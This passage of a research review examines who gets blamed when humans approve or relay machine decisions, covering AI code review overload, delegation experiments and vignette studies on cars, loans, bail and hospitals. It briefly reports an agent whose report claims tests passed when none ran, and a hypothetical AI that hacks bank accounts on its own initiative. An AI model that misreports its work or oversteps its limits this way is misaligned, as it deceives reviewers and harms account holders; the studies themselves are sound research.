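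They separate authority, the formal right to approve a change, from capacity, the ability to understand the change well enough in the time available to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been made and nobody had both the authority and the capacity for it. Whether this happens depends on *G*, the number of decisions that need approval per day, and *H*, the number a reviewer can properly verify per day.

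Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day for reviewing and a proper check takes 15 minutes. She can then verify 360 ÷ 15 = 24 changes a day. If 200 arrive and she has to approve them all, the unchecked share is

1 − *H*/*G* = 1 − 24/200 = 0.88.

So she approves 176 changes (88%) without checking them. If she divided her time equally, she would have 1.8 minutes for each change and would check none of them properly. The company would need nine reviewers to keep up, or seventeen if it doubled the number of agents.

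Many companies respond by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes things worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the passed tests instead of the code. A passed test shows only that the change met a condition somebody thought to write down. In one of their examples, a program accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains a phrase stating that the tests passed, even if the agent ran none. If the change later fails, the reviewer can cite the passed tests, but that result relied on the agent's own report.

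Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and their examples are schematic. Their argument also doesn't establish their claim that review fails completely beyond some threshold instead of getting gradually worse, because a reviewer can choose what to read. Suppose 20 of the 200 changes affect payments or passwords, and she can tell in half a minute whether a change is one of them. Sorting all 200 takes 100 minutes, which leaves time for 17 proper checks. She now approves 183 changes unchecked, more than before, but she has checked 17 of the 20 that matter most. This works only if she can recognize dangerous changes at a glance.

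"Vacuum" may also be the wrong word, because a manager had both the information and the control to prevent the problem. Nobody understood change number 150, but the manager decided that one person would approve 200 changes a day and could have calculated how little time that left for each. Romanchuk and Bondar allow for this, since one of their remedies is to make somebody responsible for whole batches of changes or for the system. Their others are to slow the agents down, or to let the software approve its own work openly and treat the results as the organisation's liability.

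*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

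All of that fits Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, but the harm it might lead one to expect had not appeared. The rates at which engineers reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat, which counts against the view that thinner review must mean worse software. However, some faults may not have surfaced before the study ended in April 2026, and He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable place to adopt AI. The reviewers' exposure to blame had still grown, because each of them had approved more code that they had read less closely.

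Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers made similar complaints about more and bigger review requests, authors who took too little care over code that AI had written for them, and tired reviewers who skimmed or skipped reviews. Using AI to help with reviewing was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. This result is correlational and the survey had a 9% response rate, but it is what Romanchuk and Bondar would predict.

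Among the 322 developers who answered questions about how their role had changed, 71% agreed that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some of the line-by-line reading they no longer do may therefore be work that machines now do well enough. Reviewers also still reject some of the code that agents help write. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that 84% of 567 requests written with AI agents were merged, compared with 91% of 567 requests by humans.

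### What an approval records

A colleague looking back at the reviewer's 200 approvals would want to know which 24 changes she had checked. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) investigated whether the records of software work could answer this kind of question. The study appeared in August 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. They collected 121 published items, including the documentation of four AI coding tools, GitHub's descriptions of its controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They did not examine code repositories, which store a program and its history, so the results show what companies say their products do and not what developers do with them.

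Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to putting the finished software into use. For each step they asked who may act, who acts and under whose name, who has to check, who is responsible under the contract, and what record remains.

The contracts generally make the user responsible for what a tool produces, and several explicitly require the user to check it, but none ties this duty to a particular step, such as approving or merging a change. Farrag and Saber found no documented record, at any step, showing that anybody had done the required check. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but its listed fields do not show whether that person approved the change or only commented on it. The entries expire after 180 days. For some agent-written changes, a person has to click a button before automated tests will run, but the click does not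 show whether they read the change.

The names in the record can also mislead. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its changes, with the person who assigned the task as co-author, while Anthropic's Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the user's account with a label in the text. The contract for Cursor, another coding tool, makes the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Cursor also sells a feature that can judge how risky a change is and approve it if the risk is below a limit the user has set. The platform records this approval as it would a human reviewer's, although a separate marker may show that an agent acted. GitHub announced a similar option on 1 September 2026, switched off by default.

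Of the 18 mechanisms that Farrag and Saber tabulated, 15 stop the work until a person or, in a few cases, software has done a check. Users or administrators can switch off, leave off or bypass most of the 15. Because a team's managers choose these settings, they usually have some say in how much a reviewer's approval means.

GitHub's individual users have an express duty to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched for volume-licence customers. This looks backwards, since large companies are better able to test software than a lone programmer. However, general law may impose the same duty on companies even if their contracts don't mention it. The "user" in these contracts is usually an organisation, so a clause that moves responsibility from the provider to the user may make the reviewer's employer responsible, not the reviewer.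 The employer would then decide whether to hold the reviewer responsible, and could identify them from the approval log.

Farrag and Saber are unusually open about how easily a claim that something is undocumented can be wrong. Other readers refuted five of their eight specific claims of this kind. Their broader claim, that no record shows the required check, held up on a further reading, but it is the same kind of claim and deserves some of the same doubt. A second, independent coder agreed closely with the first in classifying the mechanisms, though the comparison covered only 25 decisions.

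Studies of actual repositories have similar findings. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from AI agents. It attributed 126 rejections to the agent's failures and 110 to other causes, but found no visible reason for the remaining 117, a third of the sample. Farrag and Saber point out that a missing trace does not prove that nobody read the code.

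Approvals were uninformative even before AI agents arrived. Farrag and Saber cite a 2013 study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which 14% were about defects. Reviewers who seldom caught bugs would not let many more through by reading less, which may help explain why He and colleagues saw no rise in reversals. It is also unclear what a better record would look like, since reviewers would soon tick a compulsory box marked "I have read this change" as automatically as they approve changes.

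### Comparing the studies

These researchers used very different methods. Lee and colleagues report what workers said about their own jobs, which is good evidence of what the workers could see and do but poor evidence of what happened upstream. Lawton and colleagues reason about what courts would do, and Romanchuk and Bondar reason about what follows from two rates. Farrag and Saber read what companies had published, and He and colleagues counted what developers did at only one company.

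Most of these studies nevertheless describe a person who formally takes part in the decision but lacks something needed to do it well. The bank employees lacked the power to change the result, Lawton and colleagues' clinician lacks knowledge of the software, and the code reviewer lacks time. One remedy won't fix all three. Giving everybody the developer's test report would help the clinician but do little for a bank employee who cannot overrule the system and nothing for a reviewer with 1.8 minutes per change.

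Lee and colleagues treat clinicians as having real authority because they make the final decision, while Lawton and colleagues doubt that making the final decision gives clinicians much authority when they cannot assess the advice. Both could be right about different tools. A radiologist can form her own opinion from the scan before or after seeing the software's, but a doctor whose software predicts a risk from thousands of past records may have no comparable way to check the prediction.

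The studies' findings are also less independent than their agreement makes them look. Lawton and colleagues start from the risk that blame will fall on the nearest human operator, and Farrag and Saber discuss Elish's moral crumple zone and Romanchuk and Bondar's vacuum. Researchers who already have this pattern in mind are more likely to notice it.

None of these studies counted how often an organisation disciplined, sued or dismissed a worker over a machine's mistake. Their evidence that frontline workers can lack information, control or time is much stronger than their evidence that those workers end up with the blame. Farrag and Saber propose a study combining repository histories with incident records. If the records also named the people managers held responsible, researchers could compare those people with the ones who approved the faulty change and the ones who decided how many changes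 each reviewer would get.

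## Do people blame the last person to decide, even one without power?

The workplace studies could not measure who ends up with the blame. Economists can measure something close to it in the laboratory, where they set how much power each person in a small chain has and let the people who lose out take money from whoever they hold responsible. Several of these experiments build on one with students in Zurich, reported in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012).

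### Passing on an unfair choice

Groups of four players divided 20 points, worth about $2.40 each. One player, whom economists call the dictator because the others cannot refuse the division, chose between two splits. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave the dictator and a second player 9 each, and two receivers 1 each. In some sessions the dictator could instead hand the choice to the second player (the delegee), who had to pick one of the same two splits and could not hand it back.

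In sessions with punishment, one of the two receivers, drawn at random, could spend a point to remove up to seven points from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher asked both receivers in advance what they would do in every possible case, so the answers also cover cases that never arose in a receiver's own group.

A dictator who chose the unfair split directly lost 4.27 points on average, and the second player, who had done nothing, lost 0.75. If the dictator delegated and the delegee chose the unfair split, the dictator lost 1.31 points and the delegee 3.96. A dictator whose delegee chose the fair split lost only 0.24, so receivers judged delegation by its outcome.

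Many dictators seem to have anticipated this. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated and 17% openly chose the unfair split, compared with 17% and 66% when nobody could punish. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an expected 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Delegation does not seem to have hurt receivers much, because 12 of the 20 delegees chose the fair split. When receivers could punish, the unfair split came about in 39% of groups where dictators could delegate and 38% of groups where they could not.

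Bartling and Fischbacher also had people play ten rounds with changing partners, to see whether receivers would learn to punish the delegator. Receivers kept sparing the delegator, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, found the same pattern of punishment among American students playing online. In another version, receivers could only add points. They gave a dictator 3.24 points for choosing the fair split. When a delegee chose it, they gave the delegee 3.16 points and the dictator only 2.13. If bank customers behaved like this, an officer who announced an approved loan would get thanks he had not earned, but they would hardly make up for the complaints.

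The blame the Zurich delegee received was not unjust. He knew what each split would do to the receivers and could have chosen the fair one at no risk, so he meets both conditions for blame. The dictator was blamed too little, since he could have guaranteed a fair result and chose not to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can shed blame by delegating, but it does not show that people who lack control get blamed.

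In another variant, the dictator could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split with a probability of 0.4. When it did, the dictator lost 2.98 points, more than twice the loss after delegating to a person but less than the 4.64 points that dictators in these sessions lost for choosing the unfair split themselves. The second player lost only 0.68 points, so some of the blame disappeared instead of shifting to them, and the two players' total punishment fell from about 5.0 points to 3.7.

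### Each player's share of the result

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility to explain these punishments. An onlooker's beliefs about how people usually play imply some probability of the unfair split before anyone has moved. Each move can raise or lower that probability. If the unfair split then happens, a player's responsibility is his share of the total rise that the players caused. A player whose move lowered the probability has no responsibility, and neither does a die, because they assume that only people can be responsible.

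The calculation below uses the frequencies observed in the Zurich sessions in place of an onlooker's beliefs. Of the 36 dictators, 6 chose the unfair split and 20 delegated. Eight of the 20 delegees also chose the unfair split.

1. Before anyone moves, the probability of the unfair split is 6/36 + (20/36 × 8/20) = 14/36, or about 0.389.
2. Once the dictator delegates, it is 8/20 = 0.400, a rise of 0.011.
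3. Once the delegee chooses the unfair split, it is 1, a rise of 0.600.
4. The total rise is 0.611, so the dictator's share is 0.011/0.611, or about 2%, and the delegee's is about 98%.

Bartling and Fischbacher got the same two percentages by asking 32 other people to guess how participants had played and averaging the shares that followed from each guess. The receivers took a larger share from the delegator than those percentages implied. Of the 5.27 points they took from the two players, 25% came from the delegator and 75% from the delegee.

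The 2% is low because the measure compares the delegator with an average dictator. Of the 16 dictators who made the choice themselves, 6 (38%) were unfair, so passing the choice to a delegee with a 40% chance of being unfair hardly changed the probability of an unfair split. But any dictator could have chosen the fair split. Compared with that choice, delegating raised the probability from 0% to 40%, and the delegee raised it from 40% to 100%, which would make the delegator's share 40% and the delegee's 60%. The receivers' 25% lies between 2% and 40%, and either comparison can be defended.

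The same comparison fails with the die. In those sessions, 11 of the 20 dictators who kept the choice were unfair, so handing it to the die lowered the probability of the unfair split from 0.49 to 0.40. Based on these observed frequencies, a dictator who delegated to the die had no responsibility, yet receivers took 2.98 points from him. The responsibility measure still accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment across the Zurich sessions, compared with 21% for the inequality of the result and 29% for the unkindness of each player's intentions.

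The measure assigns the dictator much more responsibility when the delegee is predictably unfair. Suppose delegees were unfair nine times out of ten and dictators behaved as before. The probability of an unfair outcome would start at 0.667, rise to 0.9 when the dictator delegated, and reach 1 when the delegee chose unfairly. The dictator's share of responsibility would be 0.233/0.333, or 70%. If the delegee were certain to be unfair, it would be 100%. By this standard, a bank that passes its refusals to an officer who has to sign them keeps all the responsibility.

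### Settling the result and acting last

The Zurich delegee both settled the result and acted last, so the experiment cannot show which of the two led to the blame. *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) separated them. Five people voted in turn on a fair or unfair split between themselves and five recipients, and three votes decided it. If the votes ran unfair, fair, unfair, unfair, unfair, the fourth voter settled the result and the last voter's choice made no difference.

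Recipients took the most from the voter who settled an unfair result. They took less from others who voted for it before it was settled, and less still from those who voted for it afterwards. They did not single out whoever started it. So on average, people blame the person who settles a result, who is not always the last to act.

Individual recipients differed considerably from the average. Some punished hardly anyone, and some punished mainly the deciding voter. Others punished people according to how they had voted, whether or not the vote could still affect the outcome. A loan officer who signs a refusal after the bank's threshold has determined it is like someone who votes after the outcome is settled, and that last group would blame him for signing.

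### An intermediary with no fair option

Oexl (2012), in *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups*, reports an experiment run with Zachary Grossman that took power away from the intermediary, the person to whom a dictator could delegate the choice. Participants, mostly students in California, divided $20. The dictator could give everyone $5 or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave the dictator and the intermediary $9 each, one receiver $2 and the other receiver nothing, and they differed only in which receiver got the $2. If the dictator delegated, the intermediary could choose only between the unfair splits, and everyone knew it. In a second version, the intermediary just pressed a button that made the computer pick one of the unfair splits. A receiver could again pay 1 to remove up to 7.

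The table gives the average losses after an unfair result in both laboratories, in points for Zurich and in dollars for California.

| What the dictator could pass the choice to | Dictator's loss, choosing directly | Dictator's loss, passing it on | Second player's loss, dictator choosing | Second player's loss, choice passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person free to be fair (Zurich) | 4.27 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 3.96 |
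| A die (Zurich) | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| A person with only unfair options (California) | 2.58 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 1.72 |
| A person who presses a button (California) | 2.17 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

The intermediary with only unfair options lost $1.72, compared with $0.95 when the dictator chose. Under Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, this intermediary would have no responsibility, since the unfair result was certain before he chose. Receivers still took almost as much from him as from the dictator who had put him there. Passing the choice on was again the most profitable option, at $7.08 on average, compared with $6.25 for choosing an unfair split directly. But only 15 of the 40 dictators passed it on, and 13 chose an unfair split themselves. Oexl and Grossman suspect that some dictators felt it was wrong to get someone else to do the harm.

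This is the best laboratory evidence that people blame an intermediary who has no power over whether the result is fair, but the effect is modest. The intermediary would have lost more than half of his $1.72 without making any choice, probably because he had $9 while the receivers had almost nothing. Having to choose added the other $0.77. In Zurich, having a real choice and using it unfairly added 3.21 points. Receivers in California punished less in general, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that people take power into account.

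In the button version, pressing the button added only $0.14 to the intermediary's loss, which could easily be due to chance. A worker who only transmits a decision may therefore attract less blame than one who has some trivial say in it, such as which of two refusal letters to send. If so, employers who add a small discretionary step to make a job feel meaningful could also expose the worker to more blame. However, the evidence for this difference is weak, because only 32 receivers took part in the button version and the gap between the two versions was of borderline significance.

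Bartling and Fischbacher describe an earlier experiment by Coffman (2011) on how people punish the person who delegates. A dictator could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or take the money from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it. An onlooker punished the dictator less when the dictator went through the intermediary, even if the dictator took all $10 and left nothing to share. The onlooker could not punish the intermediary, so the experiment shows that the dictator was blamed less, but not whether the intermediary was blamed instead.

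All these experiments treat taking someone's money as a sign of blame. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Adam Hill (2015) objects that participants may not think an unequal split is wrong, and may deduct money for some other reason. The objection is fair, since players who had done nothing bad also lost money. Hill instead had people read short stories in which a legislature either did something blameworthy itself or left it to an administrative agency, and then rate how much each body was to blame. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it had delegated, even if the agency was effectively powerless to change the result. This supports the laboratory findings about the delegator. It does not settle how much blame a powerless intermediary receives, because an onlooker can excuse the delegator without blaming anyone else, as the receivers partly did with the die.

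### When somebody else delivers the news

The German loan consultants and the bank employees in earlier sections had to announce decisions they had not made. *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018) comes closest to testing that position. The experiment kept the Zurich payoffs, in euros, but the dictator always chose the split, and either the dictator or a spokesperson announced it to the receivers. Whoever announced an unfair split had to pick one of two ready-made messages. One expressed regret, and the other said that the money was needed and that the receiver would have done the same. The experiment involved 868 people in Barcelona and Valencia, and 134 of the 217 dictators chose the unfair split.

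Using a spokesperson backfired when receivers could punish the dictator and the spokesperson separately. In that case, 66% of receivers punished someone when the spokesperson delivered the news, compared with 45% when the dictator did. When receivers had to take the same amount from both, and so could not assign blame, using a spokesperson made no difference.

Garofalo and Rott attribute the increase to the message. Spokespersons mostly chose the message expressing regret, while dictators mostly chose the one about need, and 70% of receivers punished after the regret message, compared with 44% after the need message. They think receivers saw the regret as an attempt to avoid blame. When they compare cases with the same message, they find no significant effect of who delivered it. But dictators expressed regret to only eight receivers in these sessions, so they could have missed a moderate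 effect of the messenger.

Spokespersons decided nothing, but they still lost €1.14 on average to punishment, compared with €1.58 for dictators. They lost about as much when the dictator delivered the message as when they did so themselves. After a message about need, the spokesperson lost €1.00 if she had delivered it and €0.88 if the dictator had. After a message of regret, she lost €1.43 if she had delivered it and €1.56 if the dictator had. Receivers seem to have punished her for the €9 she held, not for delivering the news.

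### From the laboratory to the loan desk

Every second player in these experiments gained from the unfair split. Even those who had done nothing were penalized, which shows that gaining from the split is enough to draw some punishment. A loan officer does not usually keep the money that a refused applicant would have received, so in this respect the experiments probably overstate how much a customer would blame a powerless worker.

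In another respect, the laboratory results may understate how much people blame an intermediary without power. Receivers knew the rules, the options and every move, so they could see that the intermediary had no fair option. The applicant who scored 580 sees an officer and a signature. She does not know where the bank set its threshold or whether the officer could have departed from it, and she may well assume that he could. The receivers were in roughly the position of a court or an inquiry after the evidence is in, and even they let the delegator off more lightly than his control would justify.

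The stakes were also small. A Zurich player could lose at most seven points, or about $17, which is a poor model for a dismissal or a criminal charge. The punishers were mostly students, who clicked on an amount without hearing anyone's side. People may be more careful when they can ruin somebody, or more eager to find a culprit when the harm is serious. No program made any of the choices. The closest thing to a machine was a die, which, unlike hiring software, isn't designed to judge applicants.

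The finding about motive is the most likely to carry over to automated decisions. Without being told to, dictators delegated more than three times as often once they could be punished. A bank that fears complaints has the same reason to put somebody between itself and the customer, whether or not it says so.

In the delegation experiments, only the victims or an onlooker could punish, never the dictator, but subpostmasters had far more to fear from the Post Office than from their customers. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) studied a situation closer to an employer judging staff. An agent chose between a lottery and a safe option on behalf of a principal, who received the proceeds and then divided a sum between the agent and a third party. Principals blamed agents for the lottery's outcome, whichever option the agent had chosen. An employer who judged staff that way would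 mark a loan officer down for a default that nobody could have predicted.

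## Does a machine in the chain move blame onto the people beside it?

The closest thing to a machine in the delegation experiments was a die. Other researchers have put software into the chain, usually by asking people to read a short invented case, called a vignette, and say who is to blame. If some readers learn that a loan officer worked with a program and others that he worked with a colleague, a difference in how much they blame him probably comes from whether his partner was a program or a person.

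### Cars with two drivers

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes five studies about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver and a secondary driver, whose job was to monitor the first and step in if the first made an error. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on how far they had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. For a machine driver, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it.

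When the primary driver was correctly on course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, only the secondary driver had made a mistake. Readers blamed that driver more, by 64 points in the first study, and it hardly mattered whether the driver was a human or a machine. When the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, both had made a mistake. Readers blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, though the gap varied widely between studies.

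| Study | People | What they read | Extra points of blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short vignettes | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short vignettes | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The gap seems to come from lower blame for the machine. In the first study, a machine with another machine as backup received 68 points of blame, while one that behaved identically but had a human backup received 57. Readers rated each driver on a separate scale, so the machine's lower score did not have to mean a higher one for the human. This gives some support to Elish's claim that a human operator shields the technology from blame, which her accident cases could not establish. It gives weaker support to the idea that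 the operator takes on that blame.

The readers also did not put extra blame on whoever acted last. Being the secondary driver lowered a driver's blame by 7 points in the second study and changed it by less than 2 points in the others.

Awad and colleagues infer that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when the human and the automated driver both fail, as they did in Tempe, and that federal safety rules may be needed instead. The studies are not strong enough to support these conclusions. The gap in blame was smallest in the largest and most representative sample, at 2.6 points out of 100. A gap that size would be unlikely to change many verdicts.

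### A lending team with one machine in it

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 English speakers recruited online. Each participant read about a bank worker who assessed loan applications in a team of two, with either an AI system or a human colleague. The bank found the team responsible for an error, and nothing in the story indicated which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the worker). Some imagined themselves as the worker, and others judged someone else.

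| Study | The error | Who the worker was | Worker's share with an AI | Worker's share with a colleague | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | The reader | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Falsified finances, loans too large | Somebody else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Somebody else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Loans too large | The reader | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
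| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Somebody else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | The reader | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The worker's share rose by between 7 and 14 points when the teammate was an AI. (The paper's summary gives the first mean for the falsified loans as 65.6 and its results section as 64.6, so the largest gap is either 14.2 or 13.2.)

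Nyilasy and colleagues find it striking that people took more responsibility themselves when they worked with an AI, since people usually shift blame away from themselves. Readers in the first study still gave most of the responsibility to their partner, but they gave less to an AI (slightly more than half) than to a colleague (59%).

The averages also don't show how much people disagreed when the team included an AI. When both members were human and nothing distinguished them, most people put the slider near the middle. With an AI, the answers were much more spread out (in the falsified-loan case the standard deviation was 23 points, against 11 with two humans), so some people must have put nearly all the blame on the human while others blamed mostly the machine.

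Nyilasy and colleagues propose autonomy as the explanation, meaning how free each member seems to choose what it does. People excuse a subordinate who follows narrow orders, and they may see an AI as such a subordinate, bound by its instructions and training. The human teammate then looks like the only one who could have questioned the result. In the second study, readers did rate the human as much more autonomous when the teammate was an AI, but a statistical analysis attributed only 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average gap to this perception. Readers also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have decided that the worker was freer because they had just blamed him. An experiment that told some readers the AI could overrule the human would be a better test. Two rival explanations did worse. Readers who worked with an AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth,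 and although they thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, this did not predict how they assigned responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies. Preregistration means publishing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because every comparison points the same way and most of the gaps are large. The data and code are public.

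The slider is a bigger problem, because it didn't let readers of the vignettes blame the vendor, the compliance unit or the bank. Yet the paper opens with a loan officer, a vendor and a compliance unit who all have reasons for saying that a discriminatory outcome was not their doing. Nyilasy and colleagues' view that an even split was the only justified answer assumes that an AI can bear half of the responsibility. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would have to move the slider to 100, putting all the blame on the worker, even if she thought the worker was innocent and the bank was guilty.

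### Bail advice

An earlier pair of experiments found no difference in blame between human and AI advisers. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), 200 Americans each read about eight real defendants from Florida. A human had advised the judge on bail in four of the cases, and an AI program in the other four. The judge always followed the advice. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about the adviser, each using "responsible" in a different sense.

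Participants rated human and AI advisers about equally for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They rated humans higher on four other statements: that the adviser was assigned the task, had authority over it, had the skills for it, and should make sure it was done properly. A second experiment with 194 people, in which the human or the AI made the decision instead of advising on it, found the same pattern. The experiments detected differences as small as a fifth of a point on those four statements, so they could probably have detected a difference that small in blame.

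The bail experiments may explain part of the lending result. Nyilasy and colleagues asked who was "more responsible for the outcome", which could be read as asking whose job it was. People in the bail experiments rated humans as more responsible than machines in that sense. Some of the extra 7 to 14 points may therefore reflect a belief that checking loans is the worker's job, not that the worker behaved badly.

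The judge who follows the advice is in the loan officer's position. Lima and colleagues did not ask anybody to rate the judge, so the experiments don't show whether a judge gets more blame for following a machine than for following a person.

### Harm in a hospital

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held a hospital more responsible for a medical error when an AI was involved. About 300 people, nearly all in Britain, read about a patient harmed by an error made by an AI, a doctor, or both together. Participants rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.80 when the AI was at fault, 5.10 when both were, and 4.67 when the doctor was. They were also more likely to say they would complain or sue if an AI was involved.

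In a second study of about 600 people, Choi and colleagues varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the three arrangements, and the table also includes the two cases with no collaboration.

| How the work was done | Hospital's responsibility |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 5.59 |
| The AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role | 5.68 |
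| The AI produces an output, which the doctor reviews or builds on | 5.38 |
| The doctor makes an independent assessment and takes the AI's input into account | 4.87 |
| The doctor alone | 4.82 |

Adding a doctor who only oversaw the AI did not reduce the responsibility people assigned to the hospital. That responsibility fell to the level of the human-only case only when the doctor formed her own judgement. This is encouraging because it suggests the public can tell a real decision-maker from a nominal one if someone describes the arrangement.

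However, people rated only the hospital. When they held it less responsible, they may have blamed the doctor more, or they may have thought the care was better and blamed everybody less. Cambridge Judge Business School reports the suggestion that hospitals could benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That description would be accurate where doctors assess patients themselves. If doctors approve the software's output in under a minute, presenting it that way would be close to what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering.

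### Letting people blame the developer

Respondents in the hospital study could blame an organisation but not a worker, and the reverse was true in the lending studies. In a few recent studies, respondents could blame more of the parties in the chain.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a fictional user who tells an AI to make money, after which the AI hacks into bank accounts. When the AI had chosen the hacking itself, people gave it 74 points of blame out of 100 and the user 50. When the AI hacked on the user's orders, the user got 87 and the AI 47. So people put more blame on whoever had chosen the harmful means, even if somebody else acted last. When the roles were swapped, with the AI giving the instructions and the human doing the hacking, people rated the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done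 the same thing, which agrees with the car and lending studies.

The researchers then added the AI's developer to the story. People judged the developer to be an important cause and rated the user lower than before, but their rating of the AI did not fall. This is the most direct evidence that a person beside a machine is held less responsible when people also consider someone upstream. The user differs from a frontline worker, though, because he started the chain and wanted the money.

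The number of parties who can be blamed can also shrink. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors. They read about accidents involving generative AI, such as lost data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About a third (36%) gave the AI some of it. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.

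When people redistributed the AI's share of the blame, they often gave some of it to the user or the victim, although all of it would go to the company if they thought of the AI as the company's product. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and found it in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which somebody had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. The range is wide because it isn't obvious what counts as leakage. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10% of the blame, the user 20%, the company 40% and the AI 30%. If she later divides the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their original shares, the victim ends up with 14%, the user with 29% and the company with 57%. One could call this leakage because the victim and the user now carry some of the AI's blame, or one could say that nothing leaked because the three parties' shares are still in the same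 proportions.

People who supervise a machine don't necessarily hold it or its developer more responsible when it limits their choices. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. There were six possible responses, but for some participants an AI system cut these to four, two, or one. Participants' ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not differ with the number of options they had.

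### Patients, doctors and jurors

Surveys in medicine often let people choose from a long list of who is responsible for an error, but they still mostly choose the clinician. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, a 2024 survey of 500 people, asked who would be responsible for a medical error made with the help of AI. The options included the professional, the software company, the clinic that bought the program and the agency that approved it, and more than 80% chose the professional. When asked who had to make sure the program was safe, the largest group (46%) named the company, and only 27% named the professional. Many respondents must therefore have thought that the company should make the program safe and that the professional should answer for errors made with it. The two views are compatible, but a professional who relied on a badly tested program might reasonably object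 to being blamed.

The first answer may be partly due to its wording. The option read "the mental health professional who made the decision", which implies that the professional had control. People answer differently when the question describes no human involvement. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a 2025 survey, 75% agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results if it used AI without human supervision.

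Blame may also depend on who is judging. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of facial surgery, reports that earlier surveys found the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. Physicians have an obvious interest in that answer, but they also know more about what they can and cannot check. Junior doctors in Sydney did not fit this pattern. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, a small survey, 38% thought the clinician alone would be responsible, another 48% thought the clinician would share responsibility, and none thought the developer alone would be responsible.

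The same protocol cites an experiment in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of care. This counts against the fear that clinicians will become liability sinks, at least when the advice is standard. It is less reassuring for a clinician who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Who could receive blame | What people knew about the human's power | Result |
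|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | The human; the car or its maker | The second driver must monitor and intervene | The machine's blame falls when both err |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | The worker and one teammate | The team decides; nobody says who can overrule whom | The worker's share rises |
| Lima and colleagues | The adviser or decision-maker only | The judge always follows the advice | Blame is similar for humans and AI |
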